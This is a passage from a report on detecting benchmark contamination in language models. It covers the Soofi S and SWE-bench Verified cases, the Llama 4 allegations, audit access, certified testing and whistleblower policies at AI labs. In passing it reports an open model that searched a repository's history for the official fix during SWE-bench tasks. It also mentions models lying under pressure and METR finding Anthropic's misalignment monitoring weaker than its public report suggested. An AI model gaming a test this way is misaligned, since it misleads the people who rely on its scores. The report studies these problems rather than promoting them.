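One of the five models, BioMedLM, was a control. Its developers had trained it only on biomedical papers, so it couldn't have seen the benchmarks. The test still flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for BioMedLM or for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. Those files presumably had some natural order, such as similar questions placed together, and any competent model would assign that order a higher probability than a random one. The researchers excluded those files, which they could have mistaken for evidence of contamination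 if they hadn't used controls.

This is a reason for caution about *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the same test to several 7-billion-parameter models and flagged all of them except the base version of Google's Gemma. The flagged datasets include XQuAD, in which several questions concern the same passage. If the tester keeps those questions together in one version and scatters them in another, a model could assign the first a higher probability without having been trained on the file. But a natural order should have caused a false flag for the Gemma base model too, so some of the flags may be correct.

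### Questions used in reinforcement learning

Both tests for memory work best when a model has learned to imitate text, as in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right, so it may practise on a test question hundreds of times without learning to reproduce the question's wording.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, showed that older methods are bad at detecting contamination from reinforcement learning. They trained on half of the problems from two AIME contests and two sets of logic puzzles, using reinforcement learning, and tested whether a detector could tell which half they had used. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen contaminated question higher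 than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and three methods based on the probability the model assigned to its own answers averaged between 0.42 and 0.53.

Their own method assumes that a model rewarded for one solution will have difficulty producing a different one. The tester asks for a solution and records the model's uncertainty at each word. The tester then shows the model that solution, asks for a different one, and records the uncertainty again. If the two sequences of uncertainty are very similar, the model is probably stuck on a solution path it learned in training. The method needs only the probabilities of the few most likely words at each step, which some commercial services provide.

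The method had an average AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another, which is better than guessing but far too weak to support an accusation. The samples were also small. With 15 contaminated and 15 clean problems from each AIME contest, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09. When Tao and colleagues tried the method on GSM8K, it worked much better on questions that were probably not in the model's pre-training data. This limits its use for checking accusations, which usually concern famous benchmarks, because those are the most likely to have been in that data.

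*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) did better by looking inside the model, which requires open weights. The method blanks out important facts in a question and measures how far the model's internal values shift, compared with the shift for similar questions. It also measures the direction of the shift and the effect of rewording. Practised questions tended to cause a larger shift when facts were blanked out and less variation when only the wording changed. In the best case, the method had an AUC of 0.80 and caught 46% of the practised problems while wrongly flagging 5% of the others.

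Those figures come from 30 practised problems and 30 others, so 5% means one or two problems. The practised problems came from each model's own training data, while the others all came from AIME 2026, so a detector might partly be responding to the style of the contest. To rule this out, researchers can run the same detector on a model that trained on neither group, or test whether a simple program can separate the groups without using any model. If either method separates them, the detector's score is weak evidence of memorisation. Tao and colleagues largely avoided this problem with the AIME by splitting each contest in half.

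#### From single questions to a whole benchmark

Suppose a company used 50 of a benchmark's 500 questions in reinforcement learning, and a tester has a detector that catches 46% of such questions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The detector will flag about 23 contaminated questions and 22 or 23 clean ones. About half of the flags are wrong, so the tester can't tell from a flag alone whether the company trained on that question.

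The total number of flags is more useful. A clean benchmark would produce about 25, and 45 is about four standard errors higher. But this comparison assumes that the detector flags 5% of clean questions. If the true rate on this benchmark is 9%, an honest company would also get about 45 flags. An estimate based on 30 clean problems can't distinguish 5% from 9%.

### What a clean result leaves open

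Two good tests can seem to disagree, as they did for Mistral's models. Oren and colleagues found no sign that Mistral-7B had memorized the order of GSM8K's questions (p = 0.507). Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral's models did consistently worse on new problems than on GSM8K. Both findings could easily be right, because Mistral might have trained on problems in GSM8K's style, or on the actual questions reordered or reworded.

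The tests for memory also struggle to detect rephrased questions, which filters for matching text tend to miss. The order test detects only direct copies of a file, and the completion test detects only exact wording. A fresh-question test can still find a gap, but it doesn't show the cause. Later training can also conceal earlier exposure if it changes how a model responds, and a developer could use this to hide contamination deliberately. Oren and colleagues designed their test for accidental contamination, and say that a determined developer could make contamination nearly impossible to detect, even for someone with access to the weights.

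Positive results are therefore much more informative than negative ones. If a model recites hundreds of test questions that comparable models can't, it was almost certainly trained on them. If it recites none, it may not have been trained on them, or the test may have been the wrong one for detecting it.

### OpenAI gives up SWE-bench Verified

Developers can run all these tests on their own models too, and occasionally one publishes evidence against a benchmark it has used in its advertising. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model must fix a reported fault, and automatic tests check the repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set as tasks selected from an earlier benchmark, which people had checked to make the set more reliable. OpenAI also used such tasks in its safety work to judge how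 well its models could act on their own.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI told people to stop relying on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. The Chinese version, OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), gives the figures. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause, OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark. In at least 59.4% of those tasks, faulty automatic tests rejected working code.

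That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that always wrote working code, but never in the form the faulty tests required, could score at most about 84%. Scores were already close to that. The easiest way for a model to score higher would be to remember the official solutions, so a score above this level might be a sign of memorization.

OpenAI's other objection was that models had trained on the solutions, which it compared to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. This can happen without a manager ordering it, because the official repairs are in the public history of open-source projects and developers train their models on large amounts of public code.

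OpenAI competes with other companies that advertise their scores on SWE-bench Verified, so it isn't a neutral judge. But its criticism casts doubt on its own earlier announcements, and since the tasks are public, others can check the faulty tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though Epoch still runs 484 of the 500 tasks.

A model can also cheat during the test. Lambert describes one open model that searched a project's version history for the later fix in 24% of its attempts at SWE-bench tasks. Such a model could do badly on new tasks without this loophole even if its training data included nothing from the benchmark.

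### Why an outsider may get a lower score

Sometimes an outsider runs the same public benchmark as the company and gets a much lower score. Contamination is a poor explanation for the gap, since memorised answers should help in the outsider's run too. Many ordinary causes can produce such a gap, and Lambert's lecture gives examples.

The wording and layout of the prompt can greatly affect a model's score. A mismatched format can lower it from 60% to almost zero. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format, which surrounds each question with conversation markers, sharply lowered the MATH-500 scores of Qwen's base models. The program that extracts the answers may also search for a phrase that the model doesn't use.

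Sampling settings control how much randomness a model uses when it picks each word. According to Lambert, reasoning models need some randomness to get their best scores, and Qwen's instructions warn users not to have the model pick the most likely word every time. The limit on answer length also affects scores. When Zhang and colleagues prepared their GSM1k tests, they found that the standard limit of 256 tokens cut some models off in the middle of their reasoning, so they raised it to 1,000.

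On tasks that involve using a computer, a model's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. On one ARC-AGI-3 puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by hand for it. Time limits can also have a large effect. Giving GPT-5.2 three to five times as long on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, raised its score by 6 to 15 points.

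Finally, the software that runs the model may be faulty. Meta gave this explanation for Llama 4's uneven results. Three bugs in vLLM, a popular program for running open models, kept Kimi K2's rate of successful tool use below 20%. After the developers fixed the bugs, the rate rose to 99.9% with the same weights.

Most of these mistakes lower a score, and Lambert notes that it is far easier to lose performance through a bad prompt than to gain it through a good one. An outsider's first result is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Companies know their models' best settings and often write special prompts for important benchmarks, so they can report an accurate score for performance that few customers will ever get.

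Testing the model on new questions can help separate these causes from contamination. Suppose a company claims 80%, and an outsider gets 70% on the public questions and 69% on equally difficult new ones. Poor settings are a plausible explanation, since they should lower both scores. If the outsider instead gets 80% on the public questions and 70% on the new ones, the settings are probably fine and the model has some advantage on the public set.

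The outsider would also get 70% and 69% if the company had earned its 80% with a version it never released, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. To tell whether the gap comes from an unreleased version or from poor settings, the outsider needs the company's prompts, harness and sampling settings. An outsider who uses all of these and still can't get near 80% has good reason to ask which model the company tested.

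### What tests could show about Llama 4

Because Llama 4's weights are public, outsiders can apply all of these methods to it. The results from April 2025, such as Maverick's scores on Aider and LiveBench, came from ordinary benchmark runs, so they don't show how the model would have done on equally difficult old and new versions of the same test.

The most useful experiment would compare a finished model with its base model, since the anonymous poster wrote about post-training and Meta released both versions. If the finished model could complete hundreds of truncated test questions and the base model could not, either the exposure came after pre-training or post-training made it easier to recall questions memorized earlier. *MEGAVERSE* may have found this pattern in Gemma, where the order test flagged the instruction-tuned version but not the base version.

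The comparison can mislead a tester who looks only at probabilities. Among the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the base version of Mixtral-8x22b assigned GSM8K's questions the lowest probability, and the instruction-tuned version assigned them the highest. The two versions had similar gaps between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores, so even if the change in probability came from exposure in post-training, it gave the tuned version little more of an advantage on GSM8K.

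If a test found no sign that Llama 4 had trained on benchmark questions, that would be only weak evidence that it hadn't. Meta's post-training included reinforcement learning, and the best detector described here for that kind of training misses more than half of the questions a model has practised on, at a 5% false alarm rate.

Suppose, though, that the finished Maverick reproduced most of a benchmark that Meta had advertised, the base model reproduced none of it, and neither reproduced benchmarks that Meta left out of its announcement. It would then be very hard to believe that Meta's post-training data was clean. Even then, someone might have added the questions by accident, by downloading a popular dataset without checking it. Lambert's examples of contaminated datasets include NuminaMath, which overlapped with MATH, and Evol-CodeAlpaca, which overlapped with HumanEval.

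If only advertised benchmarks were affected, that would be evidence against an accident, though Meta might have advertised those benchmarks because the scores were unusually high. If the engineers added the questions on purpose, outsiders couldn't tell from the weights whether a manager had told them to or a few people under pressure had done it without telling anyone.

If leaders suggested using test sets and the engineers refused, Llama 4 could pass every one of these tests and the post could still be true.

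## What open training data and inside access can settle

If developers publish a model's training data, outsiders can check what is in it rather than having to infer this from tests of the finished model. In July 2026, someone found a benchmark in published training data this way.

### A benchmark in the training data of Soofi S

A consortium of German universities, research institutes and companies built Soofi S 30B-A3B, a language model for German and English, with money from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. The consortium calls the model "sovereign", partly because it was trained in Munich under European rules. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists the training datasets, the size of each, and how many times the model went through it.

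One entry in the list is AIML-TUDA/QA-base, which has 143 million English tokens and 187 million German tokens. The model trained on it ten times during annealing, a late phase of pre-training in which developers make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model and use their best data. The consortium described QA-base as paraphrases of the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks. Elie Bakouch, a machine-learning researcher, looked at the dataset and called it a light rephrasing of GPQA Diamond, the benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions.

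Soofi S had scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond (86 of 198 questions), compared with 33.8% (67 questions) for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. Bakouch estimated that the contamination accounted for about 70% of Soofi S's lead over the NVIDIA model. He was probably referring to the consortium's overall index, which averages five scores after dividing each by the best model's result. GPQA Diamond's 198 questions make up a fifth of that index. Soofi S's lead on them was about 19% of the best score, while the differences on the other four benchmarks ranged from slightly below zero to about 5%. GPQA Diamond therefore accounted for roughly two thirds of the overall lead, which is close to Bakouch's estimate.

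The developers replied that they had followed NVIDIA's practice and would remove the score. In a revised report, Droste and colleagues disclosed that the contamination affected four of the benchmarks in QA-base, and that Soofi S's score on GPQA Diamond had risen from 32.3% to 43.4%. Without that gain of 22 correct answers, Soofi S would have answered three fewer questions correctly than Nemotron 3 Nano. Some of the gain could be real improvement if the model was also learning from other data at the time, so 32.3% is probably slightly below the clean score.

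The consortium compared QA-base to synthetic data that NVIDIA had generated from benchmark questions. This comparison is only a partial defence. Paraphrasing a benchmark's training portion is a common way to prepare a model, but GPQA Diamond has no separate training portion, and all 198 of its questions serve as the test. A program that collects whatever is labelled "training" can easily pick up such a benchmark's test by mistake.

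The consortium traced the mistake to its own data pipeline rather than to data from NVIDIA, the source of most of its web text. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its model, lists 2.5 trillion new tokens of English web text and 428 billion tokens of code among the data NVIDIA released, and Soofi S trained on data from both collections. The source of the questions matters when comparing the two models, because test questions in NVIDIA's data would probably have raised both models' scores.

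There is little reason to think the consortium cheated deliberately. It published the name of the dataset and the number of training passes, which a developer trying to cheat would probably have hidden.

### Why outside tests would probably have missed it

A lead of 9.6 points on 198 questions is only about two standard errors, and a model that was simply better would also have a lead. The completion test detects only exact wording, so it might well have missed rephrased questions. A test on new questions of equal difficulty could have found a gap, but someone would first have had to write several hundred graduate-level science questions.

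The consortium's description of the dataset wouldn't have helped either, because it said that QA-base contained training portions, which was wrong for some of the benchmarks. The consortium apparently believed the description, and if it had published only that, as many developers do, readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the annealing data, but a benchmark of 198 questions is short enough that it could fit in a share that small. A reader who saw the figure in a summary might reasonably have ignored it.

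### What the other records show

The consortium's records also cover practices that outsiders usually have to guess at. To choose its German data, it trained 12 small models on different mixtures, using 100 billion tokens for each, and ranked them on the same family of benchmarks that it later used to evaluate Soofi S. This is hill-climbing, but because Droste and colleagues published all 12 results, readers can see how much the choice of mixture affected the scores. For example, the models' average accuracy in German ranged only from 65.5% to 67.4%.

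They also reported a final stage of training that they discarded because it did not clearly improve benchmark results. Choosing a version by its benchmark results is a mild form of variant selection, but in this case readers know about the discarded version.

Soofi S first scored 9.8% on Minerva-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and later scored 79.4%. The first run had cut off the model's answers before it finished its reasoning. The consortium lifted the limit and retested every model, and Nemotron 3 Nano rose from 5.6% to 64.0%. An employee who saw only the two Soofi S scores might suspect that someone had added the test to the training data between the two runs.

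The published scores are another possible warning sign. Soofi S beat Nemotron 3 Nano by 1.6 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MBPP, two old and very public sets of programming exercises. On LBPP, a set designed to avoid leaked questions, it trailed by 7.1 points. Preparation for the older tests could explain this pattern, but so could the consortium's decision to train on a smaller share of programming exercises than NVIDIA did. Anyone investigating this can at least see what went into both training mixtures.

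Contamination doesn't explain all of Soofi S's results. It led Nemotron 3 Nano by 6.7 points on a group of English benchmarks that the consortium labels "held-out", and by 2.0 points on the German ones. The consortium ran these tests itself, so it had access to the questions, and the label means less than it would for a test that an outside organisation had kept secret.

#### Gaps in an open release

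Even this release includes training data that outsiders cannot search. Soofi S was trained on the archives of 916 German newspapers and trade journals, which made up 1.3% of the data in the first phase, and the licence forbids the consortium to share them. Newspapers are unlikely to contain graduate-level physics questions, but another developer could have much more unsearchable data, or data more likely to include benchmark questions.

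Readers must also trust that the list is complete. They could check this by training the model again, but the original run took about 253,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA B200s. A method that needs less computing is to start from a saved copy, repeat a short stretch of training with the listed data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. A stretch of 1,000 steps would cover about 25 billion tokens and take roughly 240 chip-hours at the same speed. The checker would need the exact order of the data, and small differences between computers would prevent a perfect match. A dishonest developer could also add test questions during a stretch that nobody repeated.

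### The overlap in Llama 1's data

Access to the data doesn't automatically settle whether anyone cheated. In February 2025, two months before the Llama 4 release, former Meta researcher Susan Zhang drew attention to a study of the data behind Llama 1. According to Beebom, the study found more than half of the test samples from key benchmarks in the model's pre-training data. Benchmarks with "substantial contamination levels" included MMLU, HumanEval, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. Zhang was hardly neutral, since she had moved to Google DeepMind, a competitor, and raised the study in reply to a post by LeCun, but her motives don't change what was in the data.

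The study measures the share of test samples that also appear in the training data. The result can depend heavily on what counts as a match, and Beebom doesn't explain the rule. Suppose a benchmark asks questions about 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. A model trained on Wikipedia has seen every passage, so a rule that looks for long runs of matching words could give an overlap of 100%, even if the model has never seen any of the questions or answers. A rule that requires the question and answer to appear together might give 2%. Both figures would be correct, but only the 2% overlap would be much cause for concern.

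A large overlap can also have little effect on the score if the model trained on each question only once, whereas Soofi S made ten passes over its paraphrased questions near the end of training. Researchers can estimate the effect by comparing the model's accuracy on the overlapping questions with its accuracy on the rest. This comparison is imperfect because the questions that people copy around the web may also be easier.

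Inferring intent from overlap is even harder. The sentence Beebom quotes refers to substantial contamination "across both corpora", so Llama 1's data was one of two collections with the problem. If another organisation assembled the second, the most likely explanation is that both had gathered text from a web full of benchmark questions. This doesn't excuse a developer who never checked for overlap. But Zhang's joke that Meta should cite its "previous work" treats the overlap as a deliberate technique, and the study is poor evidence for that.

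Better evidence of intent would be a record showing that someone added a file containing only the test set, repeated that file far more often than the surrounding data, or switched off a filter that would have removed it. A list like the consortium's would show the first two, but the third would appear only in the code or the developer's internal records.

### What developers of closed models disclose

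Most leading developers publish neither their training data nor a detailed list of it. In 2024, *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* examined 30 developers and found that nine gave the public a way to judge how much their training data overlapped with test data. Four had released their training data, and five had published their methods for measuring the overlap and the resulting figures.

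The five that published figures were more informative than a bare statement that the data is clean. The most useful disclosures name the benchmarks, describe the matching rule, and report how many items the developer removed. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* gives roughly this much detail, including its three checks for exact, near and semantic matches. An outsider still can't repeat such a check without the data. The developer might have searched the pre-training data and forgotten the post-training data, or removed exact copies and kept the paraphrases. The Soofi consortium's mistake suggests that a developer can also make a false claim in good faith.

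A developer is much better placed than outsiders to check its own models, as the end of SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) attributes part of the benchmark's decline to "training leakage" and discusses GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in turn. OpenAI could search its own training data to find out which tasks GPT-5.2 had seen, but it had no more access to Anthropic's and Google's data than any other outsider.

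A developer can also write private tests and keep them off the web, which lets it check whether a gain on a public benchmark carries over to new questions. These tests are much less useful to customers, because nobody else can run them, judge the quality of the questions, or find out whether the team has tuned the model to them. If a model scores high on its developer's private test and low on an independent one, the independent test is usually the better guide.

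### What an examiner would need

An examiner with full access to a company could answer most of the questions outsiders can't. The allegations about Llama 4, for example, concern what was in the post-training data, which versions earned the advertised scores, and what leaders told the team to do.

An examiner with inside access would start with the data manifest, a list of every file used in training, with its source, version and number of training passes. The list would have to cover the problems used in reinforcement learning as well as the text the model learned to imitate. The examiner would then search the files for test questions, including paraphrases, and read a sample by hand. Reading is slow, but it can reveal that an ordinary-looking set of science questions is GPQA Diamond.

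A manifest could be incomplete, or someone could have edited it after the accusation. Training logs help because the computers create them automatically during the run, and they can show which files the software opened and when. During the annealing of Soofi S, each training step contained about 13,000 tokens from QA-base on average, so a detailed log of almost any few steps would have revealed its use.

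The examiner would need a list of every version the company evaluated, with the date, settings and all results, to find out which model earned which score. The examiner could easily check LeCun's remark that the team used different models for different benchmarks against this list. If the mathematics score belonged to one version and the coding score to another, the file names would probably prove it. The list would also show how many versions the company tried and whether it left out the bad results. Without the settings, the examiner might mistake a jump caused by a repaired test, such as the consortium's on Minerva-500, for a suspicious one.

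If a leader suggested blending in test sets and the engineers refused, none of these records would show it. The examiner would need internal messages and interviews. A message can be strong evidence because the writer didn't know anyone would investigate. It can also mislead, since "just train on the benchmark" might be an order, a joke, or a reference to the benchmark's official training portion. Asking several people separately how they understood it would help, especially if the examiner already had the logs and could use them to spot false accounts.

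Interviews depend on people's willingness to answer honestly, which technical skill can't guarantee. An employee who expects to lose their job for answering honestly will probably say they don't remember. Former employees may be more willing to talk, but they may have signed agreements that discourage it, and some will have a grudge.

A company could reasonably object to handing all this over, because its data mixture is among its most valuable secrets and its messages contain private information about employees and customers. An examiner could work on the company's premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and publish only the findings. But the company shouldn't choose which files the examiner opens.

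### Partial access

In practice, outside reviewers of AI companies get less access than this, and they usually look at safety. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's risk report. In that section, Anthropic had claimed that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

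METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for inside access, because someone who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring. METR's disclosure also makes its review more credible, since a reviewer who only wanted to please the company would not have mentioned the weakness.

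But METR was reviewing an argument that Anthropic had written, about a subject that Anthropic had defined. It didn't investigate whether the company had earned its coding or mathematics scores honestly, so its conclusion is not evidence about them. A benchmark examiner would need the manifest and the list of evaluated versions, which show how a model earned its scores, rather than monitoring examples, which can show how a model behaves and how well the company watches it.

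Governments have started to ask for outside checks too, again mostly on safety. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach behind California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check what the companies claim. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report's writers support this approach but concede that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", so the checking is so far less developed than the disclosure. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and one of the advisers OpenAI, though neither company could have much objected to that admission.)

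The White House's SI Force has until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors would have good reason to check hacking and biology tests for contamination, which could make a model seem more dangerous than it is, but little reason to check whether a company had inflated its score on school mathematics. Unless an audit's terms explicitly include advertised capabilities, a company could pass it and still have misleading benchmark scores on its website.

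### Secret questions and certified scores

Another approach is to make the test harder to cheat on, so that nobody has to investigate afterwards. The simplest way is for an independent organisation to write the questions, keep them secret and run the test itself. If the questions have stayed secret, a good score is strong evidence that the model can answer questions of that kind without having seen them.

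Testing a model on newly written questions is expensive. At the usual threshold of two standard errors, a tester needs about 1,500 questions in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 35%. If each new question cost $500 to write and check, a single set would cost $750,000. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the tester also has to send the questions there, and the developer could record them. The developer might promise not to train on them, as OpenAI did with the FrontierMath problems it owned, but such a promise is difficult to verify.

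Secure hardware offers a way around this. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read. The company loads its encrypted model into this area and the tester loads the encrypted questions, so neither sees the other's material. The program calculates a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file even slightly, and then runs the test. The chip signs a statement that the model with this fingerprint got this score on these questions.

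Running a test this way adds fairly little overhead, but setting it up takes specialised skill. Everyone also has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into supposedly sealed memory.

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The company first publishes a fingerprint of its model. It then runs the test and produces a proof that a model with that fingerprint gave those answers. Anyone can check the proof without learning the model's parameters. Producing it takes far more computing than running the model, which may be acceptable for a small model answering a few hundred short questions but is a serious obstacle for a large one that writes thousands of words before each answer. In the simplest version of this method, the company also has to see the questions, so they don't stay secret.

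Either method would work well against the kind of variant selection LeCun described. If a company advertised ten scores, each with a fingerprint, readers could check whether the same model had produced all ten and whether it was the model they had downloaded. The experimental Maverick that came second on Chatbot Arena would have had a different fingerprint from the released one, so readers could have told them apart without reading the small print. A company could still test 27 versions and publish only the best-scoring version's certificate, unless the tester kept a public count of the attempts.

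Neither method can show that the training data was clean. A certified test of Soofi S would have accurately reported a score of 86 out of 198, even though the model had been trained on paraphrases of the questions. A chip could in principle also certify the training by recording a fingerprint of every training file, but the entire run would have to take place on sealed hardware. Someone would still have to read the files, because a fingerprint doesn't reveal whether a file contains newspaper articles or exam questions.

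Testing a finished model on new questions can settle some of this with less effort. If a company publishes its model's fingerprint on June 1 and an independent organisation writes the questions in July, the company can't have trained that model on them, whatever else is in its data. The company could still have prepared with thousands of similar exercises, and a good result wouldn't rule out tuning to the older tests whose scores it had already advertised. But if the model scored 85% on the old questions and 60% on equally difficult new ones, the company would have to explain the difference, and an examiner would know which files to ask for first.

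## How companies treat employees who raise concerns

Most of the AI employees known to have risked a job or money by speaking up were worried about safety, not benchmark scores. The Llama 4 poster reported resigning over test sets, but nobody has confirmed that the poster worked at Meta. The safety cases are therefore the main evidence of how a company would treat an engineer who objected to a doctored score. That evidence is fairly sound where the same contract or hotline covers both kinds of complaint, but much weaker where a company has made a promise only about safety.

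### What an engineer can do

An engineer whose manager tells them to add a benchmark's test questions to the post-training data can refuse. OpenAI's (2026) Raising Concerns Policy of January 12 forbids retaliation against staff for "refusing to participate in misconduct". But it doesn't count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, so the manager could write a bad review and call it honest feedback. Nobody has to investigate a refusal, and the manager can give the job to someone else. The engineer also has a weaker case if the manager only wanted thousands of exercises similar to the test questions, a practice most people in the field accept.

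Talking to a more senior manager may clear up a misunderstanding, for example if "train on the benchmark" meant using only its official training portion. OpenAI expects its managers to pass concerns on promptly. But the senior manager may face the same deadline, or may have approved the instruction.

Many large companies also have a compliance line, a hotline or web form for reporting wrongdoing. This is probably the internal route most likely to lead to an investigation. OpenAI promises that one of its investigation teams will take the lead on any credible allegation that a colleague broke the law or company policy, though it warns that it may be unable to pursue vague reports. The engineer can stay anonymous, but if only four people heard the manager's instruction, the manager will have a good idea who reported it.

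The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) bases this on a finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. The figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier. If 90 of 100 people report internally, 10 go straight to a regulator, and employers retaliate against a fifth of each group, there will be 18 internal cases and 2 external ones. Internal whistleblowers would then account for 90% of the cases even though both routes are equally risky.

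An engineer who objects to benchmark tuning could ask the company to leave their name off the technical report, as the person who posted allegations about Llama 4 claimed to have done. This protects the engineer's reputation if the tuning becomes public, but they lose credit for the rest of their work. Readers won't know that a name is missing, and nobody has to ask why.

Resigning doesn't oblige anyone to investigate. An engineer who resigns gives up a salary and any shares they haven't yet earned, and loses access to the records that could prove the claim. They may also have fewer ways to report it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that some of its reporting channels are open only to current employees (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

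OpenAI's staff may go to a government agency without telling the company first. A regulator can demand documents that a journalist cannot get, but it chooses which tips to pursue. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, tells employers that regulators still prioritize AI-related conduct, although US enforcement has declined. It suggests that companies back up their claims about AI with evidence. A benchmark score in a launch announcement is such a claim, so a false score might interest a regulator.

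Speaking to the press is riskier because OpenAI lists "media leaks" as a form of misconduct. A journalist can withhold an engineer's name but has no duty to investigate.

An anonymous post is the easiest way to raise a concern, but nobody has to act on it, and it carries much the same risk as a leak if the company identifies the writer. The company may respond publicly, as when Al-Dahle denied the Llama 4 accusation on X a day after it appeared, but a denial doesn't show that anyone investigated.

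### What the companies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a reporting policy. Google and Meta have public codes of conduct but keep their fuller policies internal, and xAI (2025) covers the subject in a few sentences of its safety framework. The table combines these documents, the companies' survey answers, and the ratings in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

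| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public document | Full reporting policy | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Google's code of conduct | Code of conduct, harassment policy | Safety framework |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, agents, contractors | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers | A wide range of people | Employees |
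| About what | Breaches of law or policy; AI safety | Breaches of the safety framework; other concerns under internal rules | Breaches of law or the code; AI safety | Breaches of the code; rules on AI risk in preparation | Breaches of law or the safety framework |
| To whom | Managers, compliance, HR, legal, hotline, regulators | Several channels, one with an outside operator | Several channels, including one for complaints about executives | Several channels, one with an outside operator | Managers, HR, legal, government agencies |
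| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes | Yes, planned for AI risks | Yes, but no technical safeguards specified |
| Follow-up | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update in 30 days (misconduct only) | No fixed deadlines credited | Company claims deadlines of 7, 30 and 90 days | No fixed deadlines credited | No fixed deadlines |
| Evaluation integrity | Not named as such | Misleading claims about capabilities, according to the company | Misleading claims about capabilities, according to the company | Deceiving evaluators or the public about risk | Not named |

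None of the five companies specifically mentions benchmark scores. The closest item in the institute's 2025 survey was "misleading communications about AI capabilities", which fits an inflated coding score fairly well. Anthropic and Google said that their policies covered this item. OpenAI selected only the other four kinds of concern on the list, and xAI selected only breaches of law.

Outsiders can't easily check how Anthropic would treat an employee who reported a false benchmark score. The whistleblowing policy it published applies only to breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) also describes the policy as partial. An Anthropic engineer who thought a mathematics score was false would presumably have to rely on internal rules that aren't public.

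#### Misconduct or a safety concern

OpenAI's response to a concern may depend on how an engineer describes it. Suppose colleagues test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but give it only a few tries so that it will fail. If the engineer reports this as an intentional breach of OpenAI's testing rules, it counts as possible misconduct, and an investigator should gather documents and interview the people involved.

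If the engineer reports it as an "AI Safety Concern", the compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a "formal investigation". The distinction makes sense because people can honestly disagree about how many tries a model should get, but a report of deliberate cheating could end up in the same process.

A false coding score doesn't fit neatly into either category. It might count as fraud, which OpenAI lists as misconduct, and the company also welcomes reports about things not on its list. OpenAI protects people who turn out to be wrong, as long as they reasonably believed misconduct might have occurred. This protection matters for benchmarks because suspicious scores often have innocent explanations, as Soofi S's jump in mathematics did.

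#### How far xAI's promise reaches

xAI lets employees anonymously report breaches of its safety framework and promises them protection from retaliation. The framework includes some test results. For example, xAI's condition for deploying a model is that it lies less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. An employee who saw a colleague train Grok on MASK's questions to get below that limit could reasonably report a breach.

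The same employee would have a weaker case if the colleague had trained Grok on another benchmark's questions to improve its coding score, because xAI mentions general benchmark results only among the things it "may publish". The promise also refers to employees, while the people who received the WebDev Arena instructions were contractors on Outlier.

#### Who receives a report at Meta

Meta told the institute that it is writing new rules for reporting AI risks. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and all reports will ultimately go to an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the unit that builds Meta's models, so he would receive a report accusing his own unit of doctoring a safety test. Meta may have other arrangements for such conflicts of interest, but the institute gave it no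 points for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

#### The scores and their limits

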